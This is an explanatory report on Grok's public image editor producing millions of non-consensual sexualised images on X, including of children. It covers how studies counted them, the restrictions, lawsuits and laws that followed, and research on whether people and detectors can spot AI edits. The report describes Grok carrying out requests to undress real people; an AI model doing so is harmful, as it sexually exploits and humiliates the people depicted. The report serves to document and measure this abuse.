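xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its chatbot Grok into X in December 2024. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports, citing a later lawsuit by the state of Virginia, that in December 2025 all users got tools for generating and editing images. They could reply to somebody's photograph, mention Grok and type a request, such as SpaceDaily's example, "put her in a bikini". Grok then posted the altered picture publicly in the same conversation, whether or not the person in it had agreed.

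In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research organisation AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95 per cent were replies, and in 97.5 per cent of those the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. Some of the posts only asked a question, but at least a quarter asked for an image. The most common words in the image requests included "her", "remove" and "bikini".

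Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation. Some of the women in the pictures were actresses, musicians or influencers, and others appeared to be ordinary users. One woman who found a sexualised picture of herself replied that she had not given permission and demanded that it be deleted.

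Some of the people in the pictures were children. Bouchaud found 30 pictures of girls or very young women in minimal clothing in the sample of 20,000 images. In several cases, a teenager asked Grok for a harmless edit of her own picture, and other users then added abusive requests, which Grok carried out.

Nobody seems to have measured the psychological effects on Grok's victims as a group. Fontana and colleagues cite earlier interviews by McGlynn and colleagues with 75 people about sexual abuse involving images, which described isolation and damaged relationships as well as immediate distress. That research predates Grok's editor and also covered real intimate photographs, but it gives reason to expect lasting harm even when viewers know a picture is fake.

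### Counting the pictures

Four groups used software to classify Grok's images and estimate what share were sexual. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini to look for people in underwear, bikinis and similar clothing, and checked 100 images by hand. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, examined the images Grok posted over 24 hours in early January. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, and TechSpot gives Oh's estimate of their share.

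Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images with two AI models. One identified images containing women, and the other classified those images as sexual or not. The reporters then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit group, took a random sample of 20,000 and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to classify them.

| Who counted | Period | Share of Grok's images | What counted |
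| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 53% | People in minimal clothing |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | 85% | Sexualised images |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% | Sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 65% | Sexualised images of men, women or children |

The totals come from multiplying such shares by the number of images Grok posted. Conger and colleagues applied their 41 per cent to 4.4 million images and got 1.8 million. CCDH classified 12,995 of its 20,000 images as sexualised, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows, and applied that share to about 4.6 million:

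(12,995 / 20,000) × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

With a sample this large, chance could shift the result by only about 30,000 either way. The definition of "sexualised" and the classifier's mistakes matter much more. CCDH counted swimwear as revealing clothing, so its total includes pictures much milder than a nude.

The estimate for children is less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which Red Hot Cyber says CCDH's researchers checked by hand, and extrapolated to a total of 23,338 over 11 days. Another sample of the same size could easily have given an estimate anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 by chance alone.

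The totals don't show how many people were undressed against their will. CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the requests, or try to determine consent, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some users may have asked for pictures of themselves or of invented people, and one photograph could have been altered many times.

For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite research on Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. A video takes more work than a picture, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But people had to visit that forum to see its videos, whereas Grok often posted its pictures directly beneath the victim's post.

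### X's restrictions in January 2026

X first responded by warning users. A spokesperson quoted by TechSpot said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 8 January, X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers, and the number of images fell sharply.

On 14 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". DW reports that this also applied to subscribers. According to Channels TV's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026), X also promised to block users from generating images of people in bikinis or underwear where such images are illegal. The company said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

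By then Malaysia and Indonesia had announced temporary bans on Grok, and several other countries were investigating. The European Commission later opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on the duties of online platforms.

The restrictions had a clear effect on X. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10 per cent by 13–14 January. Most of that decline must have come on or before the 14th, the day of the announcement. The subscriber limit may have caused it, or X may have installed some filters before announcing them.

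The new rules did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where AI Forensics found that users could still make far more explicit pictures. On X itself, CCDH found that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

A group of American state attorneys general responded by demanding that xAI assure them its safeguards were effective and would last. The Illinois Attorney General's Office called the safeguards limited, though it acknowledged that they appeared to have reduced the volume of harmful edits.

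### What continued on X after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues studied Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after the restrictions. They repeatedly sampled Grok's public replies and collected about two million conversations, of which 51,477 contained an image made by Grok. The images were still available for 50,041 of these.

The researchers used Alibaba's Qwen3.5, an AI model, to find conversations in which someone explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok complied. It flagged 2,643. One of the researchers checked them all and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of all the conversations studied. Without the 57 in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture, the figure is 2.94 per cent.

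These percentages cannot be compared directly with the 65 per cent in January, because CCDH had counted any sexualised image, including swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request and a real person. The two AI Forensics figures are better evidence of the restrictions' effect because they use the same measure before and after. Fontana and colleagues still found the abuse throughout the five weeks, and on one day it made up slightly more than 6 per cent of the image conversations.

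Three researchers independently labelled 200 conversations and agreed substantially, but they disagreed about whether some pictures showed a real person or were intimate. Fontana and colleagues had a single reviewer assess the full set to limit how many people saw disturbing pictures, so the total depends partly on that person's judgement.

Many requests did not ask for nudity. The most common request, found in 60.4 per cent of the confirmed cases, was to make the person's clothing more revealing. Requests for a sexualised outfit appeared in 54.1 per cent, and requests to remove clothing or otherwise expose more of the body in 42.2 per cent. These percentages overlap because a conversation could contain several kinds of request.

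A small group of users accounted for much of the abuse. The 1,526 cases involved 839 people, about 4 per cent of those who had asked for an image. Of these, 170 appeared more than once and were responsible for 56.2 per cent of the cases. The nine most active users were responsible for a fifth of all cases, or about 34 each in five weeks. Suspending a few accounts could have prevented a noticeable share of the abuse, but most of the 839 appeared in the sample only once.

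About 81 per cent of the people targeted appeared to be women. Qwen3.5 classified 25 per cent as content creators, 24 per cent as celebrities and 23 per cent as private individuals, but when the researchers checked how it classified people's public roles, it was right only 52 per cent of the time. The true share of private individuals could therefore be quite different. The study does establish that celebrities were not the only victims.

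The results apply only to public conversations on X. Pictures made in Grok's app or on its website do not appear in the sample unless someone posted them in such a conversation.

In June, *WIRED*'s *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) found that people had used Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, to make and host explicit pictures and videos of celebrities and at least one politician. xAI removed the links *WIRED* found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

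Not all of that material was edited photographs. Some was stylised or entirely AI-generated, while some looked photographic, according to a summary in InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). The same summary reports that Canada's privacy commissioner preliminarily found that xAI may have broken federal law by not building in adequate protection from the start. The commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked.

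### Who is responsible, the user or the company?

In July 2026, xAI sued a user from South Carolina in a federal court in Texas, alleging that he had used Grok to make child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual images, in breach of its terms of service. In its filing, xAI described Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control" and said it had helped bring about the arrest of at least 244 users over child sexual abuse material (Novak, 2026, *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes*).

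People who say they were harmed have sued xAI. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, reports that a woman in Wisconsin alleges someone used Grok to make explicit pictures from a school photograph taken when she was 14. A group in Tennessee makes a similar claim about its members' school photographs. xAI denies responsibility and says that users, not the company, generated the pictures.

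Virginia and Oregon brought a different kind of case on 23 November 2026. Each state sued SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now owns X and xAI, along with X and the former xAI companies, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence. Both cases rely on consumer protection law. Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, sets out the differences:

| | Virginia | Oregon |
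| --- | --- | --- |
| Main allegations | The companies misrepresented their safeguards and concealed risks | The same kind of misleading assurances, and selling a product with known defects and inadequate safeguards |
| Maximum penalty for each wilful violation | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| Other demands | A court order against further violations, restitution for consumers and the return of profits | A permanent court order and the return of profits |

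The total penalties would depend on what the courts count as one violation. Oregon wants each misleading statement, omission or unfair tactic counted separately.

Virginia alleges that xAI removed industry-standard safeguards to attract users, and promoted a "spicy mode" meant to produce nudity. Its attorney general, Jay Jones, wrote that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". Virginia also alleges that X's statements in January about stopping edits of real people were false or misleading, and that limiting the tools to subscribers made the abuse profitable instead of ending it. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports a further allegation that Grok can still produce such images.

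The companies did not respond to requests for comment from the Associated Press, whose report OPB published. According to Popular AI, SpaceX referred *WIRED* to a statement that X's safety team had issued the same day. X said its network and Grok ban sexual material showing children and explicit pictures of real people without their consent. It blamed users for deliberately getting around its safeguards, and said it had strengthened its protections and was working with the police.

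No court has ruled on these allegations. OPB notes that both states draw heavily on investigations by news organisations, so their complaints should not count as independent confirmation of those findings. The states' approach partly avoids the argument that users made the pictures, because the companies themselves designed the tool and made the public statements about its safety.

### Altered paparazzi pictures

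A second kind of abuse starts with real photographs of celebrities. Dupré (2026), in *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots*, found many accounts on X posting pictures that made celebrities look ill, pregnant, drunk or unfaithful. On 2 November, one account posted pictures of the singer Miley Cyrus looking unhealthily thin and blamed a divorce. A week later, it showed her several sizes larger and asked how her body had changed so fast.

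Dupré traced many of the pictures to their originals. Cyrus looked normal in the original photographs for the first post, and the second post used an old photograph of the actress Lena Dunham with Cyrus's face added. In another picture, Cyrus appeared to be kissing an unknown woman. The original showed Cyrus with her fiancé, and the "woman" in the edited picture was wearing his clothes.

A fake is more convincing when it leaves most of a real photograph untouched, because the street, the lighting and the camera angle are all genuine. The more exactly an editing tool preserves the rest of the photograph, the more useful it is for making this kind of fake. However, there is also an original for fact-checkers to find.

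The apparent motive is money. The accounts were verified, which makes them eligible for payments from X when their posts attract enough attention, and many commented on one another's pictures. Dupré does not establish how much any of them earned. Neither X nor the posters Dupré contacted responded to requests for comment, although one poster deleted a post.

Dupré describes the pictures as altered with AI but does not name a program. Someone replaced a water bottle with a cigarette in a picture of the singer Billie Eilish, a change well suited to a text-driven editor, but a face-swapping app or Photoshop could have produced some of the other pictures. The people who altered them therefore probably used typed instructions, but this is unconfirmed.

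The harm is also harder to measure than in the Grok case. The posts spread false claims about illness, infidelity and miscarriage, and some showed celebrities' children. Dupré reports that the posts were gaining attention but does not say how many viewers believed them.

### Political pictures and false evidence

In September 2026, President Trump posted a photograph that appeared to show him with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Natalie Harp, one of Trump's aides. Experts concluded that Harp's image had replaced that of an official in the original, citing inconsistent lighting, skin tones and edges around the figure. The news site gen-ai.news reports in *Trump Shares Doctored Photo That Appears to Replace Official With Natalie Harp* (2026) that the White House had given no detailed explanation.

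The altered picture misrepresented who was at a diplomatic meeting, and no further consequence is documented. Nobody has confirmed whether the person who altered it used AI or ordinary software. gen-ai.news considers the quality consistent with current AI tools, but that is weak evidence, since skilled retouchers could replace one person with another long before these tools existed.

Some political pictures are known to have been made with Grok. Bouchaud identified more than 350 public figures in the early sample of 20,000 images, about a third of them political figures, including several heads of state. Sexual and political abuse overlapped, as CCDH's sample contained a sexualised picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch.

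Bouchaud also found Nazi symbols and propaganda for the terrorist group ISIS among Grok's images. One user had told Grok to replace one extremist flag with another. These findings don't show whether the propaganda persuaded or recruited anyone. A sexual picture, by contrast, can humiliate the person in it even if every viewer knows it is fake.

There is less evidence of fraud. The clearest example is still the people in Britain who used altered photographs of their bodies to get weight-loss drugs, some of them probably edited with typed instructions. Such fraud is hard to count because a successful fake goes to one company or clinic and never appears in public.

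### What the Take It Down Act covers

Laws can target the person who asks for a sexual fake, the person who shares it, the website that hosts it or the company that supplies the tool. The American Take It Down Act, passed in May 2025, deals mainly with sharing and hosting. The act makes it a crime to distribute non-consensual intimate images online, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images when victims report them, a rule that the Federal Trade Commission enforces.

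The removal duty came too late for the events of January, but it addresses a real problem. In an earlier test cited by Fontana and colleagues, Qiwei and colleagues reported non-consensual sexual images to X. After three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual, but it acted quickly on those reported for copyright infringement.

*It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of online communities that make sexual fakes, describes a gap in the law. Members of these communities understood that the law applied to platforms and to people who share images, but not to people who request them, promote the tools or teach others to use them. The study also warns that enforcement by a single federal agency could be selective.

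This gap matters for Grok because a user typed the request but Grok's account published the picture. A law that covers only the publisher may not reach the user, though xAI maintains that the user is responsible. A ban on distribution would also seem not to cover a picture that someone makes in the app and never shares.

Early evidence suggests that the Act did not reduce the making of sexual fakes on forums. Mr. Deepfakes closed about a week after the Act passed, though nobody has confirmed that the law was the reason. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) followed three other websites for a year and found that activity had moved there without slowing. Each recorded more posts and contributors in that year than Mr. Deepfakes had in seven years. But the study appeared in February 2026, before the removal duty began, so it tests only the effect of the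 threat of prosecution.

### Laws against the tools

Minnesota has gone further and banned nudification technology itself, which alters a photograph of a clothed person so that the person appears undressed. The law has been in force since 1 August 2026. Companies can be fined $500,000 for each violation, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

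xAI sued to block the law. It argues that the ban restricts free speech, while Minnesota says the law is narrow enough to be constitutional, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). In September a federal judge let the state enforce it while the case continues, and xAI has appealed.

The judge called the constitutional issues complex and left them unsettled. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused xAI's request mainly because the company had waited nearly three months after the law was signed and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. xAI told the court it would suspend features for users in Minnesota to avoid fines, which suggests that a large penalty on the supplier can change what a tool offers.

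The law covers images with a realistic "intimate part" that was not in the original. It therefore seems to allow pictures that put a clothed woman in a bikini, which made up much of what Grok produced in January. Broadening the law to cover them would make it harder to defend as a narrow limit on speech, since people also edit swimwear into pictures for ordinary reasons, such as advertising.

An EU ban on AI nudification apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material began to apply on 2 December 2026. Lawmakers added it to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July. EU law now covers the supply of such tools, rather than leaving victims to pursue each person who uses one.

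The AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so prosecuting an individual user remains a matter for national criminal law. A ban on tools also does not remove the pictures people have already made. The EU relies on the Digital Services Act for those, and the Commission is investigating X under that act.

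## Can people tell that a photograph has been edited?

People recognise edited photographs more often than they would by guessing, but they miss many. In two experiments from 2026, between a third and a half of the AI-edited pictures passed as real, although the participants knew they were looking for edits. Someone scrolling through a social network has no such warning and may give each picture only a glance. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025) reports research led by Matthew Groh at Northwestern University, which found that people get better at spotting AI images the longer they look.

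### Faces that never existed

Many earlier experiments tested pictures generated entirely by software. In 2022, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid published a study in which people tried to tell real faces from faces generated by StyleGAN2. According to *What you see is not what you get anymore*, 315 people were right 48.2 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Another 219 people, who saw training material about the flaws in generated pictures, were right 59 per cent of the time. Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces* reports that people also found the generated faces more trustworthy than the real ones.

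StyleCLIP uses the same generator, but Nightingale and Farid did not test edits. Unlike an invented face, an edited portrait shows a real person whom the viewer may know. However, knowing the person may not make an edit much easier to detect. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) reached the conclusion stated in their title, *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, but they also tested generated pictures rather than edits.

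The 2022 result also doesn't hold for every generator. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, people were significantly more likely to call a face real if it was real than if a diffusion model had generated it.

### Edits with the original surroundings restored

In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) tested photographs in which AI had redrawn only a marked area. The compression in latent diffusion also slightly alters the rest of the photograph, so the researchers made two versions of each edit. One was the AI's ordinary output. The other had the same new content, but the researchers restored the original pixels everywhere outside the marked area.

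In one study, 153 people from ten countries each looked at 20 pictures, one at a time and with no time limit, and decided whether each one was real or AI-edited.

| Picture | Correct answers | Called "edited" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real photograph | 71.6% | 28.4% |
| Ordinary AI edit | 63.8% | 63.8% |
| AI edit with original surroundings restored | 56.2% | 56.2% |

Nebioglu and colleagues describe people as close to guessing on the restored pictures, because 56.2 per cent is only slightly above one half. That understates how well people did. Someone who saw no difference at all would call real and edited pictures "edited" equally often, and these participants did so for 28.4 per cent of the real ones. The standard measure of this ability, d′, takes both figures into account:

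d′ = z(share of edited pictures called edited) − z(share of real pictures called edited)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and a d′ of 0 means that people are guessing. For ordinary edits, d′ is 0.35 − (−0.57) = 0.92, and for restored ones it is 0.16 − (−0.57) = 0.73. Restoring the surroundings made the edits harder to recognise, but people still did better than guessing.

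The surroundings mattered most when they included a face. The next table covers only pictures in which the edit did not change the most eye-catching part of the scene.

| Eye-catching content outside the edit | Ordinary edit recognised | Restored edit recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A face | 70.6% | 55.1% |
| Street signs and text | 61.7% | 56.5% |
| None (indoor scenes) | 57.9% | 57.3% |

In the portraits, people apparently noticed small distortions in a face that the editor hadn't meant to change. Once the original face was restored, they did no better than with indoor scenes. A correct answer in this experiment therefore doesn't prove that the person found the edit. A study from before AI editors, *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, avoided this problem by also asking its 707 participants to locate the change.

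The benchmark's edits came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and two other fairly old models. Newer editors may distort the area around an edit less, and some common tools, including Photoshop's Generative Fill, can already keep the original pixels there. So the figures for restored edits are probably a better guide to the edits people see now. Software detectors also did much worse on these pictures.

### Looking at an edit without recognising it

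A person can miss an edit by never looking at it, or by looking at it and finding nothing wrong. Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, separated these two failures by recording where people looked. In the online study, 59 people viewed 60 scenes, each either unedited or with one object replaced. The replacement was either plausible or implausible, and filled either 5–10 or 25–40 per cent of the picture. In different versions of one scene, a dog became a cat or a toaster, or a bed became a leather ottoman or a surfboard.

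FLUX.1 Fill made the edits, and Deng's software restored the original pixels around them. Another AI model then checked the pictures for visible flaws, so that a toaster would stand out for being in the wrong place rather than badly drawn.

The main analysis covers 1,704 judgements of edited pictures. Deng's figures imply that 841 of these, or about half, were correct. In 1,381 cases, the person's gaze had landed on the edited area. Even if all the correct answers came from those cases, the other 540 were wrong, so people took the picture for real at least 39 per cent of the time when they had looked at the edit.

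Attention researchers call this error "looked but failed to see". In a well-known experiment that Deng cites, most radiologists searching lung scans failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted, and many of them had looked straight at it. People can look at something without noticing it because they are thinking about another question or because it seems too ordinary to examine.

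Deng found that size mainly affected whether people looked. Large edits received 59.5 per cent of viewing time and small ones 15.5 per cent. Some of that difference arises because a large area is hard to avoid, so Deng also divided each edit's share of the viewing time by its share of the picture. An edit that covers 8 per cent of a picture and gets 16 per cent of the viewing time scores 2, twice what random looking would produce. Small edits scored higher than large ones, so they attracted more attention than their size would predict.

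Plausibility had no detectable effect on that score, but it strongly affected the judgement. An implausible object multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. If people recognised 40 per cent of plausible edits, for instance, they would recognise 59 per cent of implausible ones. Someone who sees a toaster on a bed knows that something is wrong, but has no reason to be suspicious of a cat there.

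Size also seemed to affect judgements slightly, but Deng ran twelve statistical tests, and with that many, one or two can give a significant result by chance. After a correction for this, only three effects remained significant: size affected attention, and plausibility affected both correct judgements and "looked but failed to see" errors.

Participants in the study used their own webcams, which track the eyes less precisely than laboratory equipment, and 12.4 per cent of the recorded gaze points fell outside the picture. Such errors matter most for small edits, because someone who looked just beside one may be counted as having looked at it. That would make "looked but failed to see" appear more common than it is. The study had 59 participants, and Deng describes it as pilot-scale.

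The statistical model is also simple. It accounts for some people being better at the task than others, but not for some scenes being easier, so a few unusually obvious edits could make the results look more certain than they are. However, adding a term for the scenes changed the estimates only slightly. The model still assumes that plausibility helps every person to the same degree in every scene.

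### Are small edits harder to spot than invented scenes?

Edits to a photograph are probably hard to notice. In Nebioglu and colleagues' collection, the median edit covered about 4 per cent of the picture. The rest of such a photograph is real, so its light and lettering can't contain the mistakes that often expose an invented scene. Viewers also have no original for comparison, and if the new object fits its surroundings, they have no reason to look twice.

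Some results support this. With the surroundings restored, Nebioglu and colleagues' participants recognised 59.4 per cent of large edits and 54.3 per cent of small ones. Microsoft researchers collected more evidence with an online quiz, which Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) describe in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* More than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements, and Roca and colleagues found that 62 per cent were correct. The most convincing fakes included real photographs with AI-generated elements inserted, according to TechSpot's *Think you can tell a fake image from a real one?*

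But a small edit is hard to spot only if it blends in. In *CannyEdit*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) had 137 people compare edited pictures with real ones. General users identified edits from CannyEdit, the researchers' own editor, as AI-edited 49.2 per cent of the time, and specialists 42 per cent. The figures for rival editors ranged from 76 to 89 per cent. The researchers showed only successful edits, so the test is weak evidence of how detectable an editor's typical output is. It suggests that poor blending can reveal an edit even when most of the photograph is genuine.

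Invented pictures can also be very hard to recognise. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people tried to distinguish pictures made by the image generator Midjourney from real photographs, and were right 54 per cent of the time. *What you see is not what you get anymore* summarises a much larger study, in which 50,444 participants correctly classified 76 per cent of synthetic pictures of people and 74 per cent of real ones. Results vary this widely even for invented pictures, so the choice of pictures clearly matters a great deal, and comparing percentages from different studies can't settle the question.

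A fairer test would compare slightly edited pictures with fully generated ones, using the same scenes and the same AI model for both. If people caught the small edits as often as the fully generated pictures, that would count against the idea that small edits are harder to spot. None of these experiments made that comparison. Roca and colleagues' quiz included both kinds of fake, but its pictures came from stock photo libraries and various AI models.

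Editing tools that redraw the whole photograph lose some of the advantage of real surroundings, because they can leave traces anywhere in the picture, such as the distorted faces in Nebioglu and colleagues' experiment.

### Retouched faces

Fewer studies have tested edits to faces. For *Has the Virtualization of the Face Changed Facial Perception?*, Conwill, Anthony and Scheirer (2023) edited photographs of 485 people with blank expressions. They used traditional retouching, such as skin smoothing, and "augmented reality" filters, which add virtual objects or masks. In one survey, 479 people each saw 100 pictures and said whether the person in each looked digitally altered.

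Most answers were "no" for every kind of traditional retouching, as they were for the untouched photographs. Skin smoothing and four other filters got significantly more "yes" answers than the originals, so some people could evidently see a difference. For the virtual objects and masks, most answers were "yes".

Conwill and colleagues suggest that people may have come to see retouched faces as normal. Their filters came from portrait software, not a text-driven editor, but AI edits also often smooth the skin. If viewers see smooth skin as normal, they won't take it as a sign that a photograph has been changed in other ways.

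Participants in *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?* viewed police-style lineups containing faces that the researchers had altered with photo-editing software. When the researchers later asked whether they had noticed anything about the faces, only 19 per cent mentioned editing. Others may have noticed something and not thought it worth mentioning. Even so, the task was closer to ordinary viewing than a quiz about fakes is, because the participants were concentrating on who the people were.

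### Remembering the edited version

An edited photograph can also affect what people remember. In a 2002 experiment, psychologists showed 20 people a doctored childhood photograph of a hot-air balloon ride that had never happened, and had them imagine the event over several interviews. Half came to remember at least part of the ride. However, the picture itself accounted for less than a third of the false memories, according to Fstoppers' *How a Doctored Photo Created False Memories* (2026).

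In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) tested AI edits without any interviews. They gave 200 people two minutes to look through 24 photographs, about five seconds each. The participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Afterwards, they were shown a second set of pictures, with a different set for each of four groups of 50.

The researchers used Photoshop's AI tools to edit 12 of the photographs. For example, they changed a woman's expression, added a military vehicle to a scene and removed signs of melting ice. Some groups saw five-second AI-generated videos based on the photographs. Everyone then answered questions about the original pictures, such as whether the bride had been smiling, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The table covers the 12 photographs that were edited.

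| Second set of pictures | False memories | Confidence in them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited photographs | 18.9% | 4.54 |
| Videos of unedited photographs | 23.7% | 4.38 |
| Edited photographs | 31.4% | 5.03 |
| Videos of edited photographs | 38.7% | 5.41 |

People who saw edited photographs gave about 3.8 wrong answers out of 12, compared with 2.3 for those who saw the originals again. The groups did not differ significantly on the 12 photographs that stayed unedited, so the edits probably caused the extra errors. Changes to people produced the most false memories, with 41.8 per cent after edited photographs and 19 per cent after unedited ones.

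The evidence on confidence is weaker than the averages suggest. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that confidence was significantly higher than with unedited photographs only for videos of edited pictures, not for the edited pictures themselves.

The experiment also can't show whether the edits overwrote the original memories. Participants had seen each original for only a few seconds, and the edited version was fresher in their minds when they answered. Some may have remembered both pictures and confused which came first. Either way they answered wrongly, but anyone who still had the original memory might recover it with a reminder.

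News reports in October 2026 presented this work as a recent discovery. Yildirim's *AI-Generated Content Can Plant Fake Memories, Researchers Say* (2026) draws on a Washington Post article to describe an experiment by Pattie Maes's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *研究发现：AI可篡改人类记忆，植入从未发生的虚假事件* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, uses the same article and adds that the experiment involved 24 photographs, 200 people and edits that added soldiers or changed a facial expression. These details match the 2024 study, which Maes co-wrote, so the reports are not independent confirmation of it.

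A newer experiment in the coverage tested written summaries rather than photographs. Mattea Sim of Georgetown University and colleagues showed 331 people an animation of a car hitting a pedestrian. A day or two later, the participants read an AI-generated summary that described a traffic sign either correctly or incorrectly. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that accuracy was 84 per cent with the correct summary and 45 per cent with the incorrect one.

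People can form false memories without seeing a convincing picture. Yildirim cites another study in which both AI-generated texts and deepfakes made people remember invented political scandals. IT之家 notes that deepfake videos have not consistently worked better than text alone.

A warning may not prevent false memories either. Pataranutaporn and colleagues labelled the second set "AI-enhanced", and false memories still increased. But every group saw such a label, so we can't tell from the experiment how much it helped, and people could take "enhanced" to mean better colours rather than a missing soldier. In Sim's experiment, the misleading summary influenced people even when they were told beforehand that AI had written it.

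## Can software detect, trace or block edits?

Software can search a finished picture for signs of editing, or read a mark that the editing tool left in it. Editing tools can also refuse a user's request, and other software can alter a photograph before anyone posts it so that editing tools work badly on it. Researchers have studied detection the longest, and some of that work used StyleCLIP.

### Identifying StyleCLIP edits

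In *BOSC*, Wang, Tondi and Barni (2024) trained a network to identify how a portrait had been edited. They made 18 edited versions of each of 5,992 celebrity photographs. StyleCLIP produced 14 of the versions: two expressions, six hairstyles and six changes of identity, such as turning the person into Beyoncé or Johnny Depp. InterFaceGAN produced the other four, which changed the person's smile or age. A nineteenth version was an unedited reconstruction by a generator.

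An ordinary classifier has to choose one of the edits it learned, even if the picture shows something else. Wang and colleagues wanted theirs to be able to answer "unknown". They assigned a cartoon to each kind of edit and blended cartoons into some of the training portraits:

(1 − α)x + αt

Here x is the portrait, t is the cartoon and α sets how strongly the cartoon shows. They moved the portrait to an extra class if the cartoon matched the edit, and otherwise kept its original label. To check a new portrait, the program blends in each cartoon in turn. If none triggers the extra class, the network was probably never trained on that kind of edit.

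Each test used 11 kinds of edit for training and held back eight as unknown. The program named the known edits correctly 96.2 per cent of the time. For unknown ones, it scored 90.7 on a measure called AUC. This is the chance, in per cent, that the program gives a randomly chosen unknown edit a higher "unknown" score than a randomly chosen known one, so guessing would score 50. A plain network without the cartoons named 96.7 per cent of known edits correctly and had an AUC of 87.4, so the cartoons raised the AUC by 3.3 points and lowered accuracy on known edits by 0.5 points.

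Every picture in the test came from a generator, including the unedited versions, so these results don't show that the program could find an edited portrait among camera photographs. A network can also recognise purple hair or a mohawk without finding any trace of editing.

Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CIPHER*, tested six public detectors on the harder task of telling StyleCLIP portraits from real celebrity photographs. The detectors scored between 24 and 79 per cent in a small test with low-resolution pictures. The lowest score may be a mistake. Two detectors' scores add up to exactly 100 per cent on eight of the nine collections of fakes, including 24 and 76 on StyleCLIP, which would happen if the researchers had read one detector's answers the wrong way round. Without that detector, the scores range from 36 to 79 per cent, which is still too low to rely on when checking a single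 photograph.

### Traces outside the edited area

Papers on detectors for newer editors often report much higher accuracy, but Nebioglu and colleagues found that many of these detectors barely respond to the edit itself. They tested 14 detectors and two commercial services on the two kinds of AI edit that their human participants had judged, with and without the original surroundings restored. The table shows how accurately five of these systems separated each kind of edit from real photographs, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

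| Detector | Ordinary edits | Surroundings restored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% |
| Hive Moderation (commercial) | 91.4% | 54.8% |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 92.6% | 55.5% |

Nearly all the new errors were missed edits. Hive caught 83 per cent of the ordinary edits but only 10 per cent of the restored ones. It rarely raised a false alarm in either case, so a user might not notice how many edits it missed.

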